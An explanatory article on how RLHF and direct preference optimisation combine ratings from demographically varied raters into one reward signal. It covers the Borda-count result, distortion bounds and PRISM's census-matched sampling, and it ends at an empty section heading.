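# Pooled or Group-Specific: Aggregating Human Preferences Across Demographic Groups When Training Language Models

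## How ratings from many people become one training signal

A large language model writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this in pre-training, from an enormous body of existing text, but pre-training alone does not produce a useful assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a strong model that has had only pre-training and is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Developers therefore train the model further, partly on people's judgements of which of several answers is better.

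People's judgements of a language model's responses vary with religion, nationality, age and ethnicity, and also among people who match on all of these. A developer who trains one model on thousands of such judgements has to reconcile them. The standard method does so through the arithmetic of the training procedure, whether or not anyone has considered what that arithmetic favours. Research on aggregating preferences across demographic groups examines what the arithmetic does and what a developer who knows who gave each rating could do instead.

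### From a comparison to a score

The training signal starts with preference data, which records which model responses people preferred or how highly they rated them. Developers collect these judgements from people called raters, for training or evaluation. A rater sees a prompt (the text a user might type) and two or more responses to it, then picks the best response, ranks them all, or scores each one. Some developers also ask how strongly the rater prefers one response to another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an eight-step scale for this in its early work.

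Most of that extra detail never reaches the model. Lambert explains that developers usually reduce each rater's answer to a record of which response was chosen and which was rejected. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. So a rater who slightly prefers one response and a rater who finds the alternative offensive typically leave identical records.

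Raters can judge only a tiny fraction of what a model might write, so developers fit a reward model to the preference data to score the rest. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small addition that makes it output a single number for any response to any prompt. OpenAI established this method with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs, and fitted a reward model to the rankings from about 33,000 prompts.

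The usual formula for the fitting is the Bradley–Terry model, which links scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $r(x,y_1)$ is the score of the first response to that prompt. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the constant 2.718…, turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

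Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a 3 on one prompt does not mean the same as a 3 on another. Two reward models fitted to different groups of raters do not share a zero either.

Fitting works by penalising wrong predictions. For each comparison the penalty, or loss, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

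where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. If the reward model puts the chosen response two points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the chosen response two points behind, the loss is 2.13. The training software adjusts the reward model until the total over all comparisons is as small as it can get.

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses and 80 of them choose the first. The total loss is smallest when the formula gives the first response an 80% chance of winning. That probability corresponds to a score gap of $\log 4$, or about 1.39, so this single number summarises all 100 judgements.

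An 80% preference for the first response can come from two very different groups of raters. In one, everyone leans mildly towards the first response and picks the other one time in five. In the other, 80 people would always choose the first response and 20 never would. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When the conflict is real, the fitted score is closer to an election result than to a measurement. Under idealised conditions, the scores rank the responses exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would.

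### From a score to a trained model

The next stage is reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries things, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole sequence, from human comparisons through the reward model to this last step, goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective is

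$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$\pi$ is the language model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before this stage. $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ is the average score of the responses that $\pi$ writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, the model would drift towards strange text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, and it would tend to converge on one high-scoring answer.

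The size of the penalty, $\beta$, matters a good deal when raters disagree. The best achievable model multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the original model wrote the two responses from before, with their reward gap of 1.39, equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the odds become four to one, which matches the raters' 80–20 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become about a million to one, so the model almost never writes the response that 20 people preferred. Halpern and colleagues warn that, because of this amplification, a flaw in how the reward model combines judgements can look minor in the scores but be large in the finished model.

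A popular shortcut removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the solution just described and solved it for the score. The score of a response then equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, that extra term cancels, and the loss becomes

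$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising the direct preference optimisation loss pushes the language model towards chosen responses and away from rejected ones, most strongly for pairs it currently orders wrongly. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, this method did at least as well as the longer procedure. But it uses the same comparisons and assumes the same formula, so it still reduces an 80–20 split among raters to one implicit score gap. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every objective in this family amounts to a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers intended it as one.

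Preference data is now one of several training signals. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF and related methods alongside instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the answer without a rater. Preference data is still needed for style, tone and subtler judgements that software cannot check, such as how to reply to a grieving person. AI systems also make many of the comparisons that people used to make. Academic studies find that these synthetic comparisons perform about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know how much of each kind they use. Using an AI judge that follows written principles only moves the difficulty to deciding who writes them.

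### What changes when each rating carries the rater's attributes

A standard preference record contains a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Training on such records uses pooled preferences, meaning that it combines all raters' judgements into one dataset and ignores who gave them. A richer record also includes the rater's sociodemographic attributes, such as age, gender, ethnicity, religion or country. PRISM, a public dataset, includes these attributes by linking each participant's ratings to a survey about that person.

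Adding columns for raters' attributes does not change the reward model if the fitting procedure ignores them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that takes the attributes as an input and predicts $r(x, f, y)$, the score that a person with attributes $f$ would give to response $y$ to prompt $x$. Without $f$, this is the ordinary reward model. With $f$, the developer must also draw up a list of attribute profiles that represents the people the system will affect, predict a score for each profile, and combine the predictions by a stated rule, such as an average. The ordinary fit combines people's preferences implicitly, whereas here the developer has to write the rule down, which lets other people object to it.

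There is evidence that the ordinary fit serves some groups badly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions reward models score highly on controversial topics with those of demographic groups and found a poor match for several groups. Prompting a finished reward model to adopt a target group's outlook was not enough to fix the mismatch, which is a reason to account for demographic attributes during training.

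A developer who holds attribute-linked ratings has four broad choices:

- Pool: treat every rating alike and ignore who gave it.
- Weight the groups: train one model, but decide deliberately how much each group's ratings count.
- Train separately: use group-specific preferences, so that each group's ratings produce their own reward model or language model.
- Seek agreement: look for responses that several groups accept, even where no group ranks them first.

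These choices can overlap. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for instance, treats each country in an international opinion survey as a group with its own rewards and compares several ways of merging those rewards to train a single model.

### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists recruiting raters and combining their ratings as separate design decisions, though discussions of fairness in preference data often conflate them. A developer can get either one right while getting the other wrong.

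The choice of raters shapes the preference data. Coyne notes that OpenAI favoured applicants for InstructGPT who agreed with its own researchers at least 75% of the time, whereas Anthropic in the same year did not filter its raters by agreement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI's procedure aligns the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". They also tested the model on labellers who had supplied no training data, who preferred its answers over those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers did. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals, but weak evidence about kinds of people whom OpenAI never recruited, and the researchers called for more work on broader groups of users.

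The way developers combine ratings can undo careful recruitment of raters. Many take a majority vote on each comparison before training the reward model, so an 80–20 split is treated as 100–0. This discards the minority's views even if the panel mirrors the population perfectly. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented sociodemographic groups in this way. Coyne points out that a representative pool of raters does not ensure that the reward model reflects their differences, and he calls it self-defeating to recruit people for their varied experience of harm and then average their answers.

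Weighting can raise the influence of a group with few raters, but it cannot supply the views of a group with none. The problems compound when developers examine neither how they recruit raters nor how they combine the ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors as optimising an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

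According to Coyne, whether a developer should correct for group membership depends on what the ratings are for. If raters only stand in for the developer's own judgement, a minority's different preferences are no reason to reweight the ratings. Weighting by group may be justified if the ratings are evidence of what a community thinks, or if the raters act as its representatives.

### An invented example

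The numbers in this example are made up. A user types, "I'm struggling with a loss," and the model can give one of three responses. The secular response offers sympathy and practical advice with no mention of religion. The faith-based response refers to God and prayer. The mixed response adds to the secular one a short passage on faith for anyone who wants it. The table shows how much each response is worth, from 0 to 10, to the people in two groups.

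| | Secular | Faith-based | Mixed | Share of population | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-religious people | 10 | 0 | 8 | 45% | 75% |
| Religious people | 0 | 10 | 8 | 55% | 25% |

The example assumes that each rater always picks the response they value more and that everyone in a group has the same values. Real groups are far less uniform. It also assumes that a value of 10 for a religious person is worth as much as a value of 10 for a non-religious person, which no one could establish from any set of comparisons.

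The developer sees only the raters' picks, not the values in the table. A non-religious rater picks the secular response over the mixed one, a difference of two points, and the mixed response over the faith-based one, a difference of eight. The dataset records both picks the same way, as one response chosen and one rejected.

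## What pooling all ratings optimises

Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled picks from the invented example ranks the three responses by how many comparisons each one wins, regardless of how much each win mattered to the person who made the pick. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the same holds for any mixture of raters and identified the ranking rule as the Borda count.

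### The Borda result

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model as an input. When a developer pools ratings, the rater's identity is hidden context, and so are the rater's mood and their reading of the instructions. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of the whole pool that picks response $a$ over response $b$. The Borda count of $a$ is its average win rate against the $n$ responses on the list:

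$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

A response's comparison with itself counts as half a win. According to the theorem, the fitted score of $a$ is higher than that of $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. It rests on four assumptions:

- Unlimited data: the developer knows every $p(a,b)$ exactly.
- Random pairs: every pair of responses comes up equally often, and which rater sees a pair does not depend on the pair.
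- A free score for each response: the fit can move one score without moving any other, which a real neural network cannot do.
- A small penalty on large scores: if every rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no best fit exists. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$, with $\lambda$ a small positive number, guarantees exactly one.

The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in any score leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response $a$ that condition is

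$$\lambda r(a) + \sum_{c \neq a}\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(c)) - p(a,c)\big] = 0$$

Without the penalty term, the condition requires the formula's predicted number of wins for $a$ to equal the actual number. Individual predictions may be wrong as long as the total is right.

Now move the actual wins to the other side and add half a win to both sides for the comparison of $a$ with itself. The left-hand side becomes $f(r(a))$, where

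$$f(t) = \lambda t + \sum_{c}\sigma(t - r(c))$$

and the right-hand side becomes $n \cdot \mathrm{BC}(a)$. The function $f$ is the same for every response and always rises with $t$. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score, and the reverse. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of predicted and actual wins back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, well before anyone trained a language model on it.

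In the invented example, 75% of the raters are non-religious and rank the secular response first, the mixed one second and the faith-based one last. The other 25% rank them in the opposite order, so raters split 75–25 on every pair.

| | Beats secular | Beats mixed | Beats faith-based | Expected wins | Fitted score | Mean value to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.76 | 7.5 |
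| Mixed | 0.25 | – | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0 | 8 |
| Faith-based | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 0.5 | −0.76 | 2.5 |

With these scores and a negligible penalty, the formula predicts that secular beats mixed 68% of the time and faith-based 82% of the time. The true rate is 75% for both, but the predictions add up to the required 1.5 wins. No scores could match all three pairs, because a 75% win rate needs a gap of 1.1. If secular scored 1.1 above mixed, and mixed scored 1.1 above faith-based, secular would score 2.2 above faith-based instead of 1.1.

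The secular response wins even though the mixed response has the highest mean value. Reinforcement learning then widens the lead. If the original model wrote the three responses equally often, training with a drift penalty of $\beta = 1$ makes it write the secular response 59% of the time, the mixed one 28% and the faith-based one 13%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes the secular response more than 99.9% of the time.

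### How far the result carries over to real training

In practice, developers do not compare all pairs of responses equally often. Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for any distribution of candidate responses, as long as the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from it. A response's Borda count is then its win rate against a random draw from that distribution. In the invented example, the mix of candidates does not affect the ranking because raters split the same way on every pair.

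Pooling ratings can give the top score to a response with a lower mean value, depending on which other responses it is compared with. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case with three responses. 60% of raters value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A beats each of the others 60–40 and has a mean value of 6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C. But B beats C 90–10, which gives B 1.3 expected wins to A's 1.2, so B gets the top score. Without C, A comes first. With all three, A leads only if C makes up less than a quarter of the candidates.

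Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase of C would increase C's share of the candidates. The ranking of A and B could therefore depend on how often a model generated a third answer that hardly anyone likes best. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but it requires a definition of "close".

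Two other departures from the assumptions change the rule. First, developers who replace each split among raters with the majority preference before fitting get the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win and would put A first. A US–German study discussed later compares majority votes with keeping every rating. Second, a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when scores depend linearly on fixed features of the responses, the fit can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first, something the Borda count never does.

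Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a small simulation, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, every rater valued an option at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued it at twice its number and half at zero, so the mean value kept rising smoothly. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at option 0.8. The simulation confirms the mathematics in a setting designed to suit it, but nobody has shown that a large reward model trained on sparse comparisons follows the Borda count as closely.

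### What comparisons leave out

A response's Borda count is equivalent to the fraction of the list it beats in each person's ranking, averaged over people. This loses information about how strongly each person prefers one response to another. In the example, a non-religious rater's two-point and eight-point preferences are each one step in the ranking, so they count the same.

Suppose that religious people valued the mixed response at 1 instead of 8, perhaps because they found its short passage on faith patronising. They would still rank it between the other two, so every pick in the dataset and the fitted scores would stay the same. But the mixed response's mean value among raters would fall from 8 to 6.25, and the secular response would have the highest mean, at 7.5. Pooling therefore selects the response with the highest mean in only one version of the example, and the developer cannot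 tell from the picks which version is true.

More data of the same kind does not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations that compare a response worth 0 to everyone with a second response. In one population, the second response is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, a mean of 1. In the other, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, a mean of −1. The raters split 50–50 in both, so any method that uses only their choices must rank the two responses the same way for both populations, and that ranking does not match the mean values in one of them.

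Whether this is a defect depends on who has the strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose raters are mostly from high-income families. Most of these raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be quite dangerous, since the people who feel most strongly may want something harmful.

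The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. If 40% of the raters in the example were religious rather than 25%, honest ratings would give the secular response 1.2 expected wins, the mixed response 1.0 and the faith-based response 0.8. If the religious raters falsely ranked the mixed response first, it would rise to 1.4 and win, which they prefer to the secular response winning. At 25%, misreporting fails because the mixed response reaches only 1.25 expected wins, against 1.5 for the secular response.

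### Numerical ratings

A developer could instead ask each rater for a numerical rating and fit the reward model by least squares, which minimises the squared differences between predictions and ratings. The mean is the single prediction that minimises these differences, so a model that can give each response any score will, with enough data, give each response its mean rating. In the invented example, the scores are 7.5, 8 and 2.5, and the mixed response scores highest.

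That works only if a rating of 8 means the same thing from everyone. Suppose the religious raters dislike extreme answers and compress their ratings into the range from 4 to 6. They give the faith-based response a 6, the mixed one a 5.6 and the secular one a 4. Their preferences have not changed, but the pooled means become 8.5 for secular, 7.4 for mixed and 1.5 for faith-based, so the secular response wins again.

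Rescaling each rater's answers to fill the whole scale would correct for raters who use only part of it. But it would also assume that the difference between the best and worst responses matters equally to everyone, and some raters may not much care which response they get.

The same difficulty appears in the theory behind averaging. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies weighted sums of individual utilities by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. According to the theorem, if society's preferences obey the usual axioms of rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not determine the weights, and multiplying one person's ratings by five has the same effect as giving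 that person five times the weight.

Ratings on a scale also reward exaggeration, since a rater can pull the mean down further by giving every disliked response a 0. One of the rules Wojtowicz and colleagues propose removes this incentive by using only the direction of each preference, not its strength. A developer may therefore have good reason to discard the strength of preferences, even when raters are willing to report it.

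There are intermediate options. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons from each rater, instead of one, are enough to recover the mix of preference types in the population, under certain assumptions about how those types are structured. They also suggest that the time a rater takes to choose may indicate how much the choice matters to that rater. Adding up values across people still requires a common scale with either method.

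### How much average value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the cost of working from comparisons alone. Their yardstick, distortion, comes from voting theory. It divides the best achievable average value by the average value that people get from the trained model, and takes the worst case over all possible populations:

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average value}}{\text{average value from the trained model}}$$

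A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 4 means people could end up with a quarter of the value available to them. In the invented example, the ratio for the secular response is 8/7.5, or 1.07, using the rater pool's values. For the actual population, which is 55% religious, the secular response is worth only 4.5 on average and the ratio is 1.78. Gölz and colleagues assume that the developer draws raters at random from the users, so their bounds do not cover the loss caused by an unrepresentative rater pool.

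They also assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1 and that people's choices are partly random. A person who values response $a$ at $u(a)$ and response $b$ at $u(b)$ picks $a$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $\eta$ describes how decisively people choose. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, which already denotes the drift penalty here.) If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6.

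Inconsistent choices help the developer because they leave some information in the totals about how strongly people care. People who hardly care pick almost at random, so their picks largely cancel out, while those who care a great deal pick consistently. Under the older assumption that everyone always picks what they value more, as in the invented example, the Borda count's distortion is unbounded.

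Gölz and colleagues compare reward-model training and direct preference optimisation with a newer method, Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning estimates how often each response beats each other response, rather than giving each one a single score. It then looks for a model whose responses win at least half the time against those of any rival model. If one response wins a majority against every other response, and nothing limits how far training can move the model, the method always picks that response. In the invented example, it too would choose the secular response.

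| Method | No limit on drift from the original model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training (RLHF) | At least about $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$; no bound at all if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently |
| Direct preference optimisation | Same as RLHF | Same as RLHF |
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |
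| Any method, with one comparison per rater | At least about $\eta/2$ | At least about $\eta/2$ |

The exact value behind "about $\eta/2$" is $\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$. When $\eta$ is 4.6, this equals 2.34, so Nash learning guarantees 43% of the best achievable average. The upper bound for RLHF without a limit on drift is the square of 2.34, about 5.5, which guarantees only 18%. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be far smaller.

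The unavoidable part of the loss arises because $\sigma$ flattens out as the difference in value grows. If one person has ten times as much at stake as another, their probability of choosing the response they prefer is not ten times as far from 50%. Gölz and colleagues build their lower bound on this. For example, suppose about 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. With $\eta$ at 4.6, every comparison then comes out 50–50 across the population. The special response is worth 0.19 on average and the others 0.08, but the comparisons don't reveal which response is special, and a guess from a long list will almost certainly miss it.

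The exponential loss instead arises when the comparisons concentrate on responses that the original model almost never writes. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a response C that most people love, but the limit on drift prevents training from making C common. Training is then effectively choosing between A and B, and their scores depend almost entirely on how each does against C.

Suppose 96.5% of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 3.5% value B at 1 and the other two at 0. A then wins 4.3% of its comparisons with C and B wins 4.4%, so B gets the higher score and training favours it. But A's average value is about 0.21 and B's is only 0.035, so favouring B reduces average value sixfold. As $\eta$ increases, the same construction works with a smaller minority and the loss grows exponentially.

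### The reply of 2026

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply, centres on whether that construction resembles real training. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", and one of its four authors, Nika Haghtalab, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the original model writes.

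They analyse a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a fixed range. Let $B$ be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the original model's output. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\eta B$. When the two distributions match, distortion is of order $\eta$, which is the best any method can achieve up to a constant factor.

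The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over every possible mismatch, and leave open what happens when there is no mismatch. Oko and colleagues limit the mismatch and clip the rewards. Because $B$ is a logarithm, it stays fairly small even when the mismatch is large. A factor of 10 gives a $B$ of 2.3, and a factor of 1,000 gives 6.9. In the construction with responses A, B and C, the original model could write C arbitrarily rarely, so the mismatch had no limit.

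A developer who collects comparisons on the current model's own responses is probably close to the matching case, while one who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses may be far from it. The 2025 result is therefore better evidence against careless reuse of comparisons than against RLHF itself. However, both papers analyse one prompt at a time or idealised training, and neither measures the loss in a deployed model.

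A group can be badly served even when the average is as high as possible. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole, not subgroups. In the invented example, the secular response gives the rater pool 94% of the best achievable average, but non-religious people get their full 10 from it and religious people get nothing.

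### When pooling is harmless

Pooling preserves a ranking that everyone shares. If everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, the correct answer wins more comparisons and gets the higher score, even if some people care more than others. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat this as a minimum requirement for any aggregation rule, since there is no conflict to resolve when preferences are identical.

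Disagreement is also harmless if it is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues split each person's value for a response into the population's mean and that person's deviation from it. Suppose the deviations for different responses are independent and follow the same distribution, and either response can win when their mean values are close. The fitted scores then rank the responses by mean value, because a response's chance of being preferred to any given alternative depends only on its mean and rises with it. Errors from occasional misreading or hurried clicking may come close to meeting these conditions.

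The disagreement in the invented example is very different. A non-religious rater values the secular response 2.5 points above the pool's mean, and a religious rater values it 7.5 points below. For the faith-based response the signs are reversed, and for the mixed response nobody deviates. The deviations have different distributions for different responses, and a person's deviation on one response reveals their deviation on another. The same pattern is likely whenever religion, politics or culture drives the ratings.

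Researchers can detect such cases without knowing the raters' attributes. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, and measured how much of the variation in scores the responses explained. They used a dataset in which some labels reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no record of which. In one version of their method, the responses explained 89% of the variation when the model was trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% on the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% on the mixture.

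An ordinary reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of 187 test pairs, and one trained on a mixture of the two kinds of label did so in 25.1%. When the researchers scored each response by the low end of its estimated range, their best model reduced that to 13.4%. The experiment is only indirect evidence about demographic groups, because the conflict was between two sets of instructions and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had relabelled a random half of the dataset by the opposite standard.

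Careless raters and divided raters both lower the explained share, so a low share also does not distinguish noise from real conflict. Asking the same people again would help to tell them apart. A rater who clicked in a hurry will often choose differently the second time, whereas the religious raters in the example would pick the faith-based response every time.

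## Census-matched samples and what they can represent

In the invented example, the pooled fit ranked the secular response first because 75% of the raters were non-religious. Nobody chose 75% as a weight, but it acted as one. If group $g$ supplies a share $s_g$ of the comparisons, and a share $p_g(a,b)$ of its picks favour response $a$ over response $b$, the pooled win rate is

$$p(a,b) = \sum_g s_g \, p_g(a,b)$$

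A group's weight is its share of the comparisons, not its share of the people, so a rater who completes six conversations counts six times as much as a rater who completes one.

A pooled result therefore describes a population with those group shares, whether or not such a population exists. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and argue that a claim to represent people's preferences is incomplete until it specifies which people. For the message about a loss, the developer might mean the adults of one country or the people who use the product, and the two choices can require opposite corrections. If 75% of the product's users are non-religious, the rater pool already matches them, and adjusting it to the country's 45–55 split would make the result less representative of users.

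When the target population is a country's residents, the census gives each group's share of the population. A developer can use these shares before collecting ratings, by recruiting a census-matched sample, or afterwards, by weighting the groups in the finished sample to match them (post-stratification).

### How PRISM recruited its raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains census-matched samples from two countries and smaller samples from many others. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in November and December 2023. All of them were recruited through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online research. They earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

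Kirk and colleagues first surveyed each participant about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model, then asked them to have six conversations with models. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two about something that people in their community or country disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that the participant didn't see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good, because they wanted participants to apply their own standards.

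Prolific could supply census-matched samples only for the UK and the US, and as of August 2026 its *What is my target population* still lists no other country. The samples are matched on age, ethnicity and gender (Prolific's term is "sex"). According to Prolific's *How to create a representative sample*, the company divides the requested number of people into subgroups and gives each subgroup its census share. Its guidance now describes matching on combinations of these traits, such as Asian women aged 30 to 40, but Kirk and colleagues reported that the samples they used did not match the census on combinations.

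For the rest of the world, the researchers ran separate recruitment studies, each with at most 100 places and nearly all limited to a single country. They balanced these studies by gender where they could. They wanted each global region to be similarly represented, but the available workforce made this difficult. For example, every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa.

The UK and US studies supplied 727 of the 1,500 participants. Pooling the whole dataset therefore gives nearly half the weight to two countries with about 5% of the world's people. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest that researchers remove or thin out the two national samples when they want a global picture. Community Alignment, a later survey, covers five countries.

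### How closely the samples match the census

Prolific's minimum for a census-matched sample is 300 people, so Kirk and colleagues opened 300 places in each country. Two cyberattacks then interrupted many participants, some of whom returned after Prolific had given their places to others. The researchers kept everyone and ended up with 386 people in one country and 341 in the other. (Their appendices disagree about which country had which.)

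The researchers then compared the samples with recent census data. They left out people who withheld demographic details, people who described themselves as non-binary (a category missing from the census tables), and people whose conversations were not evenly spread over the three conversation types. That left about 283 people in the UK and 297 in the US. The UK sample was fairly close to the census but had too few people aged 65 and over. The US sample had too many white and middle-aged people, and too few in a combined category that included Hispanic, Indigenous and Middle Eastern participants.

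To correct the skew, the researchers worked out how many of 300 people should fall into each combination of age, gender and ethnicity. They drew that number at random from each group, or kept everyone if the group was too small. This left 243 people in the UK sample and 230 in the US sample, both below Prolific's minimum for representativeness. Gaps of up to about seven percentage points remained. The UK sample still had too few older people, and the US sample still had too many white participants.

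Discarding people from large groups cannot make up for people the researchers never recruited. They had no Asian women aged 45 to 54, and matching the census shares would have required 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24. Kirk and colleagues also point out that a smaller sample matches the census better on the three measured attributes but is likely to match it worse on everything else.

"Everything else" includes religion, the attribute that matters in the invented example. PRISM recorded participants' religion but did not match on it. Of the 1,500 participants, 851 had no religious affiliation, 487 were Christian, 42 were Jewish, 31 were Muslim, five were Hindu and three were Sikh. A national sample could have the right shares of women, young people and ethnic minorities and still have the wrong share of religious people.

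A sample that matches the census on some attributes can still differ from the population on others. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2024) compares American participants from Prolific with a nationally representative sample on a survey about AI. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, and roughly on ethnicity and region, but its members were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. These differences could plausibly affect which chatbot answers people prefer, and matching on age, ethnicity and gender does not directly remove any of them.

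PRISM also required participants to be fluent in English. Kirk and colleagues screened for people living in the country of their birth, to avoid filling the samples with expatriates. The screen was imperfect because some Prolific profiles were wrong or out of date, but it still tended to exclude immigrants, who are part of a country's population. Of all participants, 59% had a university degree, and only 10% were unfamiliar with language models.

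Everyone in the sample had joined a research platform and chosen this task. Prolific warns that its representative samples do not fully cover people who stay off such platforms. No set of census quotas can make a group of volunteers equivalent to a random sample of the population.

### What PRISM's rankings show

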